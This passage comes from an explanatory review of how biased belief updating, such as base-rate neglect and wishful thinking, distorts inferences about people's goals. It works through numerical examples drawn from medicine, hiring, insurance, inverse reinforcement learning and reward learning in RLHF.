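The size of the distortion varies greatly with the task. Benjamin's estimate of c for a single draw in paid experiments is 0.86, which would turn a ratio of 2 into 2.2. Under the power rule that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to single cards, a ratio of 2 would become 2.1, but a ratio of 10 would become 35. The larger ratio is distorted more because people with high stakes wait for strong signals, which they underweight most. The observer's error would be smaller if people act with more confidence than they report.

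### A doctor who seems to fear missed disease

In the next case, the whole distortion comes from the prior. A doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for a disease that one in ten of them has. Here a is the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated, and b is the harm of treating a healthy one. The doctor considers the two equally bad, so should treat anyone who is more likely than not to be sick.

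Suppose the doctor has a c of 0.8 and a d of 0.4. The prior odds of 1 to 9 then count as 1 to 2.4, and the doctor starts treating when the test results favour disease by 3 to 1. At that point the doctor thinks the chance of disease is 50 percent, but it is 25 percent. An observer who assumes Bayes' rule infers a b/a of 1/3 and concludes that the doctor fears missed disease three times as much as needless treatment.

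The same doctor would seem to have different values in a different clinic:

| Patients with the disease | Correct probability at which the doctor starts treating | How much worse missed disease seems to the doctor than needless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10 times as bad |
| 10% | 25% | 3 times as bad |
| 50% | 50% | equally bad |
| 90% | 75% | a third as bad |

Laidlaw and Russell study a method, called inverse decision theory, that would make this mistake. It calculates each patient's probability of disease from the records and looks for the cutoff at which the doctor begins to treat. From that cutoff, the observer can infer how bad the doctor considers one error relative to the other. Laidlaw and Russell prove that clear-cut cases don't help with this inference, since every doctor decides them the same way, and that the observer needs enough patients near the cutoff. Halving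 the margin of error takes about twice as many decisions. But the patients near the cutoff are also the ones for whom a doctor's updating errors change the decision, so an observer with the wrong updating rule is misled most by the most informative cases.

The method does allow for some imperfect doctors, such as one in a hurry who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can often still recover exactly how a doctor weighs missed disease against unnecessary treatment, provided the doctor makes the best possible use of whatever data they consider. A doctor who neglects base rates fails this condition, but the failure is hard to see. This doctor considers all the data and ranks the patients correctly, but puts the cutoff in the wrong place, and so treats exactly the same patients as an unbiased doctor who fears missed disease. *Machine Predictions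 and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), which models doctors treating suspected urinary infections, allows for two other reasons why doctors might treat similar patients differently. They may value the outcomes differently, or differ in how precisely they can read the diagnostic signs.

Laidlaw and Russell also propose using inferred costs to test for unfair treatment, for instance by checking whether a doctor has different cutoffs for patients with and without insurance. Suppose the disease affects 10 percent of insured patients and 1 percent of uninsured ones. The doctor in the table would appear to worry much more about missing the disease in uninsured patients, although the doctor cares about both groups equally.

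### Mistaken beliefs that look like prejudice

Economists who study discrimination face this problem in real data. They usually ask whether an employer dislikes a group or has correctly noticed that its members are less productive on average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that the employer may instead be wrong about the group. They reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 65 discussed whether the cause was taste or belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

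In their model, an employer uses Bayes' rule to combine a group's average productivity with an applicant's test score, and hires anyone whose expected productivity clears a bar. Suppose the average counts for 20 percent and the score for 80 percent, the bar is 6, and both groups really average 5. An employer who knows this hires anyone who scores at least 6.25. If the employer wrongly thinks that one group averages 4, its members need at least 6.5. An observer who assumes the employer's beliefs are accurate would conclude that the employer holds that group to a higher bar of 6.2, and would call this prejudice.

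Bohren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants acted as employers. They saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and said how much they would pay to hire each one. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. Americans and Indians had done equally well on the questions. Women had done worse than men, and the gap in performance was much larger than the gap in offers. If the employers' beliefs were accurate, these offers would imply prejudice against Americans and against men.

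Bohren and colleagues asked employers what they believed and found that they expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and women to do only slightly worse than men. These beliefs explained most of the apparent preference for Indians, and the remaining preference, if anything, went against Indians. After employers learned the true averages, their offers moved in the direction expected if they had corrected their beliefs. The employers' error was in their prior beliefs about the groups, not in their updating rule, but it misled an observer in the same way, enough to reverse the sign of the inferred preference.

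### When wishes affect beliefs

With wishful updating, a change in the person's goal changes their belief too. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, models this by letting the payoff in an event affect belief as if it were evidence about how likely the event is. A single parameter, here called ψ, sets the weight of this evidence. It is positive for optimists and negative for pessimists. With two hypotheses, a simple version is

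log odds of A = λ + ρ + ψ × (payoff if A − payoff if B)

Suppose someone owns a stake in a business and will gain a if it succeeds or lose b if it fails. The difference in payoffs is a + b, so they keep the stake as long as λ + ρ + ψ(a + b) exceeds κ. An observer who assumes Bayes' rule infers a κ that is too low by ψ(a + b). If ψ is 0.35 and a and b are both 1, the owner seems to mind losses half as much as they enjoy gains. If a and b are both 2, the owner seems to mind losses a quarter as much, and if both are 3, an eighth as much. The observer wrongly concludes that the owner has a taste for risk that grows with the stakes.

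*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) finds more generally that optimists tend to adopt beliefs that make them behave as risk seekers. In its model, an optimist may even assign zero probability to a bad outcome. An owner who did this would keep the stake however large the possible loss, and the observer would conclude that losing didn't bother them at all.

The effect is stranger when the action is a precaution, such as when the walker who hates rain, and so thinks it less likely, decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it lowers her utility by one unit. The table is for a ψ of 0.2 and an observer who finds the correct odds of rain at which she starts to carry the umbrella.

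| True cost of getting soaked | Cost the observer infers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.3 |

When walkers' dislike of rain is 6 or less, the observer can tell which of them dislike it more, but underestimates how much more. Above 6, wishful thinking grows faster than the value of the umbrella, so the walkers who hate rain most look like those who hardly mind it. Many different goals can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour. It is unclear how often this happens, because the evidence for wishful updating is mixed.

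### Paying for one more opinion

Base-rate neglect can also make people gather far too much information, because someone who discounts old evidence may never become sure enough to stop. Benjamin and colleagues call this a learning trap, and it affects people who plan ahead as if they were Bayesians.

Suppose a collector must declare a painting genuine or fake, and the right answer is worth $10,000 more to her than the wrong one. She starts at even odds and can consult independent experts, who are each right 90 percent of the time. She weighs each new opinion correctly (c = 1) but underweights her previous belief (d = 0.5). If every expert says the painting is genuine, her confidence rises to 90, 96, 98 and then 98.4 percent, and never passes 98.8 percent. A Bayesian would be 99.9 percent sure after three experts.

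If an opinion costs $500, the trap does no harm. After two experts agree, the collector thinks she has a 3.6 percent chance of being wrong. Eliminating that chance would be worth only $357, so she stops, as a Bayesian would. If an opinion costs $50, a Bayesian would continue until one answer led by three opinions. The collector would never stop, because further opinions would seem worth up to $83 each even if she were 98.8 percent confident, and she never becomes that confident. Cheaper information therefore leaves her worse off, which Benjamin and colleagues found can happen in their model.

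An observer who sees her pay $50 for a tenth opinion after nine experts have agreed will struggle to explain it. A Bayesian in her position would put the chance of error at about 1 in 390 million, so the tenth opinion would be worth $50 only if it protected her from a mistake costing more than $19 billion. The observer would find it more plausible that she enjoys consulting experts.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the same thing can happen when people examine their own preferences. Someone choosing between apartments may keep thinking about size, location and rent without becoming confident about which matters most. An observer could easily mistake this for not caring which apartment they get.

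### When a helper acts on the wrong goal

These errors are sometimes harmless. If the noise is on the log odds, an observer who has misread the doctor will still predict perfectly whom the doctor treats, as long as the disease stays equally common. The errors also disappear when the two terms of the bias formula cancel, which can happen if the evidence and the prior point in opposite directions. In clear-cut cases, a moderate mistake about someone's goal rarely changes what is best for them.

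However, people often infer goals for purposes other than prediction. Laidlaw and Russell want to infer how bad a doctor considers each kind of error, partly so that someone can find a better decision rule than the doctor's instead of copying flawed decisions. Suppose a machine infers that the doctor considers missed disease three times as bad as needless treatment, calculates every probability correctly, and recommends treatment on that basis. In the clinic where one patient in ten is sick, it recommends treating everyone with at least a 25 percent chance of disease. The doctor was already treating exactly these patients, so the machine's correct probabilities don't improve the decisions.

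In a clinic where half the patients are sick, the machine does worse than the doctor. Neglecting the base rate makes no difference at even odds, so the doctor correctly treats patients who are more likely than not to have the disease. The machine still recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease is at least 25 percent. It would treat a patient with a 30 percent chance, whom the doctor would rightly leave untreated, and seven in ten such treatments would be needless. The collector's helper could do similar damage. If it thought she enjoyed expert opinions, it might find her cheaper experts instead of getting three opinions and showing her all of them at once, which could free her from the trap.

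The same risk arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes the traditional method as learning a reward function from people's preferences between examples, then training the model to maximise that reward. Any mistake in the reward function therefore becomes part of what the model is trained to maximise. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related case, in which the learner calculates beliefs from an inaccurate model of the world. The belief error adds to the error in the estimated reward separately from the error due to limited data, so collecting more comparisons does not remove it. *Human irrationality* found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference far more than differences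 between the biases did.

An observer who knew c and d could undo the distortion, since the act-or-decline formula rearranges to

true κ = c × inferred κ − (c − d)ρ

For the doctor in the first clinic this gives zero, which is correct because the doctor considers the two mistakes equally bad. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) suggests estimating c and d from separate data, usually people's stated beliefs in controlled experiments. The correction then works only if the person uses the same weights in the clinic as in the experiment.

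## Whether choices can separate beliefs from goals

To correct its inference about the doctor, an observer would need to know the doctor's c and d. It cannot estimate them from the doctor's choices alone, however many it observes, because beliefs and goals affect choices only in combination. It also needs either another kind of data or an assumption about what the doctor values.

### Probability times utility

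In the expected utility formula, each state of the world contributes its probability times the utility of the outcome there. Someone who thinks a state is twice as likely, relative to the others, therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares twice as much about what happens in it. In general, let q be any other set of probabilities that gives every possible state some chance, and rescale the utilities to match:

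U′(a, s) = U(a, s) × p(s) / q(s)

If U′(a, s) = U(a, s) p(s)/q(s), and q(s) is positive for every state s, then Σ q(s) U′(a, s) equals Σ p(s) U(a, s) for every action a. A person with beliefs q and utilities U′ therefore makes the same choices as a person with beliefs p and utilities U.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same to a person in every state. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives an example where this is implausible. An illness has left a man paralysed, and he may recover within a year. For $10,000, his wife can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't, so if a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But she may value money more if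 he recovers, because they could enjoy it together.

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he doesn't | Her probability that he will recover |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 3 times as much | 75% |
| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 81 times as much | 10% |

All four rows imply the same choices between bets on his recovery. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability relies on the usual assumption, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was "serious, but I am willing to live with it".

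Some theorists don't think this is a problem, because every row predicts her bets equally well. But it matters when someone wants to know her belief for another purpose. For example, an investor who consults a property expert wants to know where the expert thinks prices are going, not which house the expert will buy.

The same ambiguity can make people look biased. Suppose the supporters of two rival parties all think the election is a toss-up, but would value a dollar 1.5 times as much if their own side won. Each would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if their party wins. A researcher who treated these prices as probabilities would conclude that both sides were 60 percent confident of victory, and might attribute the disagreement to wishful thinking. In an earlier paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas warns that stakes in the outcome may distort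 measurements of self-serving beliefs, without denying that people hold them. Barron's correction for hedging dealt with a problem of this kind.

### Recovering the belief with a proxy

Tsakas reviews several methods that economists have proposed for separating beliefs from goals. One, by Karni, relies on payments that grow without limit, so a researcher would have to spend enormous sums or ask about hypothetical payments. Drèze proposed looking at what people do to influence the outcome, which doesn't work when the outcome is already settled. Others have proposed asking people to choose between bets under hypothetical probabilities. Lu's method is based on how often people choose each option as their information changes, and may require a lot of data.

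Tsakas's own solution adds a second uncertain event, called a proxy, in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. A researcher offers her bets on which he received. Some count only if he recovers, and others only if he doesn't. Within each set, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so it no longer matters how much more she values money when he is well.

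Suppose her bets imply a 75 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 33 percent chance if he doesn't. If R is her overall probability of recovery, these must average out to the 50 percent she was told:

0.75 R + 0.33 (1 − R) = 0.5

This gives an R of 40 percent. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance (a quarter of 40 percent) that he gets the placebo and recovers. Since half of all patients get the placebo, her probability of recovery on the placebo is 20 percent. That is also what she believed before the trial, because a placebo changes nothing.

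The method still assumes that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This is much easier to accept than the assumption that she values money equally whether he is well or paralysed. If there is no trial, the proxy could be whether a doctor who predicted his recovery is an expert or a charlatan.

The calculation also assumes that the wife's answers follow Bayes' rule. If she held the same views about the drug and the placebo but had a c of 0.5, her answers would be 63 and 41 percent, and the researcher would conclude that she had originally put his chances at 29 percent, when she had actually put them at 20. The researcher can use the proxy to separate her beliefs from her stakes, but cannot also learn her updating rule from it.

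### Many goals for the same behaviour

The problem becomes more general if the observer knows nothing about how a person makes decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can simply produce the behaviour regardless of the reward function.

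Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on cloudy days and leaves it at home on clear ones. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly | Picks the best action |
| To get wet, or failing that to carry an umbrella needlessly | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule about clouds |
| To follow the rule about clouds, for its own sake | Picks the best action |
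| To break the rule about clouds, for its own sake | Picks the worst action |

More observations would not help, because every row predicts the same behaviour. Acting on the wrong row could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, its actions would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

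When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last three rows can be described by that behaviour program plus a few extra instructions, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as simple.

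Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to separate this effect from how much each person likes chocolate. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as rational. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

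It is also the weaker part. A reasonable explanation may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since human behaviour is complex too. If people do pursue goals with a flawed procedure, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both the goals and the procedure, and the explanations in the last three rows would then be slightly longer than the one in the first. The same argument may also apply to physics, where a single "law" could list every event in the history of the universe, yet physicists still find simplicity a useful guide.

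The minus signs are harder to dismiss. A strict preference for the shortest program would exclude them, but only because leaving them out saves a few symbols. That is a weak reason to trust a helper that could otherwise do the opposite of what someone wants. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run. An observer who already knows what someone would do in every situation still has to decide what the person wants.

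The observer could ask people directly, but would then have to assume that they usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people must share many of them, because people routinely agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

With biased updating, plausible explanations of a choice are a bigger problem than absurd ones because they are harder to dismiss. Few observers would believe that a woman always tries to get wet and always fails. But the investor who waited for strong evidence before buying could plausibly be either a very cautious Bayesian or a less cautious person who underinfers.

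### Inferring rewards with a slightly wrong human model

In practice, observers assume a model of the human and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is safe. An observer with unlimited data who assumes noisy-rational choice will infer a reward function with the right best actions if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often in every situation. The observer will also rank all the other courses of action correctly only if they are wrong about nothing except how noisy the person is. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best action has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

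Some biased updaters meet the first condition. Someone who underinfers still makes the right choice most of the time in every situation, provided they start from even odds and consider both mistakes equally bad. The doctor who neglects base rates fails the condition because, in the clinic where one patient in ten is sick, he or she usually treats patients with a 30 percent chance of disease, who should go untreated by the doctor's own values.

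Skalse and Abate also found that an observer who is wrong about the person's discount rate, or about how actions change the world, is not guaranteed to identify the best actions correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that even tiny errors of this kind can lead to an inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one, although Skalse and Abate had expected small errors to do little harm.

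Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, even when the observer's model of the person is right. Suppose a person gets 950 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it one period later. If points in the next period are worth 95 percent as much as points now, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the person behaves as if neither existed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour reveals a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind. These adjustments are harmless as long as the discount rate is right. But if the next period's points are really worth 96 percent as much, a person who visits the room loses 10 points overall, or 10,000 if the gain and loss are a thousand times larger. An observer who wrongly assumed 95 percent could not tell whether such gains and losses were part of the person's goal.

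Small errors about behaviour can matter just as much. A person who chooses tea 50.1 percent of the time slightly prefers it to coffee, and one who chooses it 49.9 percent of the time slightly prefers coffee, so people with opposite rankings can behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including noisy-rational choice, has this weakness.

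These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that an observer might avoid some of them by considering fewer reward functions, for instance by excluding those with strange rewards for entering and leaving rooms, as long as the true reward function is still included. It would also do little harm if the observer got the person's preference between two drinks wrong when the person likes them almost equally.

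*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for people who pursue a slightly wrong goal. If one reward function close to the true one explains a person's behaviour in every environment, a machine that learns it will do about as well in a new environment as the person would. But the doctor who neglects base rates does not meet this condition. To an observer who assumes the doctor follows Bayes' rule, the doctor seems to consider missed disease three times as bad as needless treatment in the clinic where one patient in ten is sick, but only equally bad in the clinic where half are. Under that assumption, no single reward function explains the doctor's choices in both clinics.

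How much it matters whether choices can separate beliefs from goals depends on what the observer wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate a person doesn't need to know the person's true goals. A wrong reward function can also be useful for making recommendations in familiar settings. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent using a model of drivers' preferences estimated from 110 million trips.

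### Varying the stakes

More choices do help if the observer assumes that the person maximises expected utility and updates by the exponent rule. In the act-or-decline model, the person acts when cλ + dρ exceeds ln(b/a). A researcher who sets the stakes, a and b, can find how strong the evidence must be before the person acts, then repeat the measurement with different stakes.

The table does this for three people who start from even odds. Each entry is the likelihood ratio at which the person begins to act.

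| Possible loss compared with possible gain | Bayesian | Person with c = 0.5 | Bayesian who minds losses three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 81 | 27 |

If the researcher used only stakes of 3 to 1, the last two people would look the same. With all three rows, they are easy to tell apart. Each time the stakes triple, both Bayesians need three times as much evidence, while the person with a c of 0.5 needs nine times as much. If k is how many times as much the person minds a dollar lost as a dollar gained, the required evidence is

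λ = ( ln(b/a) + ln k − dρ ) / c

A graph of λ against ln(b/a) therefore has a slope of 1/c, whatever k is. The researcher can then find d by changing the prior odds by a known amount. But if the person doubts the prior they were given, the doubt and k affect λ in the same way, so the researcher can't tell them apart and has the same problem as the wife.

The same approach works when choices are noisy, if the noise is on the log odds. A one-unit increase in λ then raises the log odds of acting by βc, and a one-unit increase in ln(b/a) lowers them by β. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the size of c, which neither effect gives alone.

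However, the researcher has to know how the person values the payoffs. Suppose a Bayesian minds a $3 loss nine times as much as they like a $1 gain, and a $9 loss 81 times as much. This person would need likelihood ratios of 1, 9 and 81, the same as the person with a c of 0.5. In general, if someone treats stakes of b to a as if they were (b/a)^g to 1, the slope of the graph is g/c, and no set of such choices can separate g from c.

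One remedy is to offer the same stakes on rolls of a die, where there is nothing to update. If the person accepts stakes of 3 to 1 only when the odds of winning are at least 9 to 1, and 9 to 1 only when they are at least 81 to 1, then g is 2. This assumes that they treat the odds of a die roll the same way as odds they work out from evidence.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar ambiguity in models of repeated decisions, where choices cannot reveal a person's reward function, beliefs and discount rate all at once. Researchers can recover the beliefs if they can treat the reward as known, for example in a game where a win is worth 1. Even then, behaviour may leave researchers uncertain about much of what an agent believes about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore looks for the range of actions an agent might take in a new situation, instead of a single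 predicted action.

### Asking people what they believe

If a doctor is unsure whether to treat a patient and says the chance of disease is 50 percent, an observer can conclude that the doctor considers treating a healthy patient as bad as not treating a sick one. Bohren and colleagues used stated beliefs in this way to show that apparent prejudice was mostly mistaken belief.

The inference depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately. Suppose someone minds a loss nine times as much as they like a gain, so they act once they are 90 percent sure of a gain. If they dislike stating extreme probabilities and say 80 percent, the observer will infer a ratio of 4 instead of 9. Paying people for accuracy can encourage careful answers, but the payment then depends on the outcome, and people with a stake in that outcome may value the money more in one state than in another.

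Observers also can't learn much about a person's updating rule from their reported beliefs without knowing what evidence the person had. Suppose everyone in a group started at 50 percent, and the strongest evidence available to any of them justified 80 percent. Someone who reports 90 percent must have overreacted, but someone who reports 60 percent could be a Bayesian who saw weak evidence or an underreactor who saw strong evidence. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) shows how to calculate every mix of underreaction and overreaction that could explain a population's beliefs. The more the researcher knows about who could have seen what evidence, the fewer mixes remain possible. Sometimes all the remaining mixes involve underreaction on average, so the researcher can conclude that the group underreacted on average without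 knowing which members did.

### Designing signals to detect bias

Chen and colleagues choose the evidence so that a single action reveals how biased a person is, without asking for the person's beliefs. They assume the linear rule, in which w is the weight a person keeps on the prior.

In their two-coin example, the probability that the coin is the fair one should fall from 50 to 36 percent after one head. A person who cares only about average winnings will decline the bet on another head only if they still think there is more than a 46 percent chance that the coin is fair. If they decline, their belief has moved no more than a quarter of the way to 36 percent, so w is at least 0.75. If such a person takes the bet, w is 0.75 or less.

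To test for a different w, the researcher needs evidence of a different strength. Chen and colleagues work this out for a choice like the one in the act-or-decline model. Let μ₀ be the prior probability that the state is good, and μ* = b/(a + b) the belief at which the person is indifferent, with μ₀ below μ*. The researcher knows the true state in each round and announces in advance how the signals will depend on it. To find out whether w is above or below some threshold τ, the researcher always sends signal G when the state is good, and sometimes sends it when the state is bad, so that the correct belief after G is

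(μ* − τμ₀) / (1 − τ)

A person whose w is exactly τ will then be indifferent. Someone less biased will act, and someone more biased will decline.

Suppose the prior is 20 percent, the gain and loss are equal, and the researcher wants to know whether w is above 0.5. The correct belief after G should be 80 percent, because someone with a w of 0.5 will then stop at 50 percent. To achieve this, the researcher always sends G in the good state and sends it 6.25 percent of the time in the bad one. The other signal, B, proves that the state is bad, so everyone declines and the researcher learns nothing. The average number of rounds before a G appears is

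(μ* − μ₀) / ( μ₀ (1 − τ) ) + 1

which is 4 here. Higher thresholds take longer to test, and some are impossible. If w is above 0.625, even proof that the state is good would not bring this person's belief up to 50 percent, so they would never act, and the researcher could not tell how far above 0.625 it was.

With more actions, one round may be enough. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent and can bet on either state, but will bet only if they are at least 70 percent sure. A signal that is right 90 percent of the time would move a person with a w of 0.5 to exactly 70 percent in whichever direction it pointed, so whether someone bets shows which side of 0.5 their w is on. Chen and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best signals in general, and prove that a researcher testing one threshold gains nothing by changing the signals between rounds. To estimate w more precisely, the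 researcher can test a series of thresholds, halving the range of possible values each time.

These tests require the researcher to know the person's prior and utility function. A risk-averse Bayesian could turn down the coin bet and be wrongly classified as biased, and repeating the test would not correct the error. In the four-round example, a Bayesian would be 80 percent sure after G, but would still decline if they minded losses more than four times as much as they liked gains. Chen and colleagues conjecture that bias cannot be detected if both the prior and the utility function are private.

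Varying the stakes and the evidence together can also help, if the prior is known. Suppose one person has a w of 0.5 and weighs gains and losses equally, while another is a Bayesian who weighs losses four times as heavily as gains. After evidence that justifies 80 percent confidence, both will risk at most $1 to win $1. After evidence that justifies 95 percent confidence, the biased person is only 57.5 percent sure and will risk at most $1.35, while the Bayesian will risk up to $4.75.

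## Tests of goal inference with a wrong model of the person

An observer cannot separate a person's beliefs from their goals using choices alone, so it has to assume a model of the person, and that model will probably be at least slightly wrong. To find out how much the error matters, researchers mostly use simulations, because they can't look up a real person's goal to check the answer. They simulate a person with a known goal and a known bias, then test how well an observer recovers the goal from the person's behaviour.

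### Biases in the planning equation

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan planted eight kinds of bias in the equation that describes how a rational person plans ahead. Such a person values each state of the world, s, by

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ), summed over the next states s′

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if delayed by one step.

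Each bias changes one part of the equation. A short-sighted person has a γ that is too low. An optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes. If two outcomes are equally likely but one is worth a unit more, the better one might seem 73 percent likely to them. Someone with an illusion of control raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, an action that works 80 percent of the time seems to work 94 percent of the time.

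The main simulations used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, and the reward in each could be one of four sizes, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule to the candidates. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer that always considered all 64 candidates equally likely would score 4.16.

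Observers who treated a biased person as noisy-rational could score worse than if they had made no inference. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The observer assumes the person considered both and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

An inexact model of a person's bias could still help an observer infer their goals. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often inferred goals much better than those who assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of observers who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

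None of these biases is an error in learning from evidence, but we can do a similar calculation for the investor who gives evidence a weight of 0.5 and minds losses three times as much as she likes gains. Suppose she considers 20 companies, each with evidence that favours success by 9 to 1, and buys shares in ten. The observer initially considers loss ratios of 1, 3 and 9 equally likely, and assumes noise on the log odds with a β of 1.

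| Evidence weight the observer assumes | Final probability of the true ratio, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 5% |
| 0.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 90% |

The observer who assumes the person follows Bayes' rule would have done better to keep the initial 33 percent. Making a rough allowance for underinference corrects much of the resulting error.

### Why biased people can reveal more

When the observer modelled a person's bias correctly, it sometimes learned more about the person's goals than it would have if the person were rational. Seven of the eight biases had this effect at some strength. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

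The explanation comes from information theory. If the observer's model is correct, then on average

log loss = initial uncertainty about the goal − information that behaviour carries about the goal

The last term, called mutual information, depends on how much behaviour varies with the goal. Suppose someone likes tea more than coffee, and the observer wants to know whether the difference is 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. A rational person always chooses tea, so the observer learns nothing about the size of the difference. A noisy-rational person with a β of 1 chooses tea 73, 88, 95 or 98 percent of the time, so an observer who saw enough choices could tell the four cases apart. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some problems an observer learns nothing about the goal from rational behaviour but can identify it completely from noisy-rational behaviour, however many candidate goals there are.

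They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in all four cases, so the observer's log loss was 1.38, the same as guessing. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. The log loss fell to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four candidates to two.

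An updating error could be informative in the same way. The doctor with an evidence weight of 0.8 and a prior weight of 0.4 might see a patient who has tested positive for a disease that affects 1 percent of patients. The result favours disease by 20 to 1, so the correct probability of disease is 17 percent. A Bayesian doctor would not treat this patient, whether they considered needless treatment as bad as missed disease or twice as bad. The biased doctor would put the odds of disease at about 1.7 to 1, and would treat if they considered the two errors equally bad, but not if they considered needless treatment twice as bad.

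An observer who knows both weights can therefore learn something from this doctor that the Bayesian would not have revealed. But an observer who assumes the doctor follows Bayes' rule would see the doctor treat and conclude that the doctor considers missed disease at least five times as bad as needless treatment. *Human irrationality* acknowledges that an observer gains from a bias only with a precise model of it, so biases still need to be studied.

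### When small errors stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can when actions vary continuously. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose goal is very far from the inferred one.

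To illustrate the construction, suppose someone sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. People with one extreme goal are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval. The interval is so narrow that they still hardly ever do so, and the model describes their behaviour well overall. But if the one setting the observer saw lies in that interval, it is overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal, which the observer misses by relying on the model. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the recorded data would have to fall where the model is wrong about the person.

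They also prove a more reassuring result. On average,

squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / m) × error in the human model

where the error in the model is a standard measure of the difference between predicted and actual behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number m measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the goal. The result requires the logarithm of that probability to be a strongly concave function of the goal. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less likely as some reward increases, further increases cannot make it more likely again.

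Many biases satisfy this condition, but wishful thinking may not. The guarantee does not cover the walker in the earlier umbrella example. As her dislike of rain grew, she first became less likely to leave the umbrella at home, and then more likely because she increasingly believed that it would not rain.

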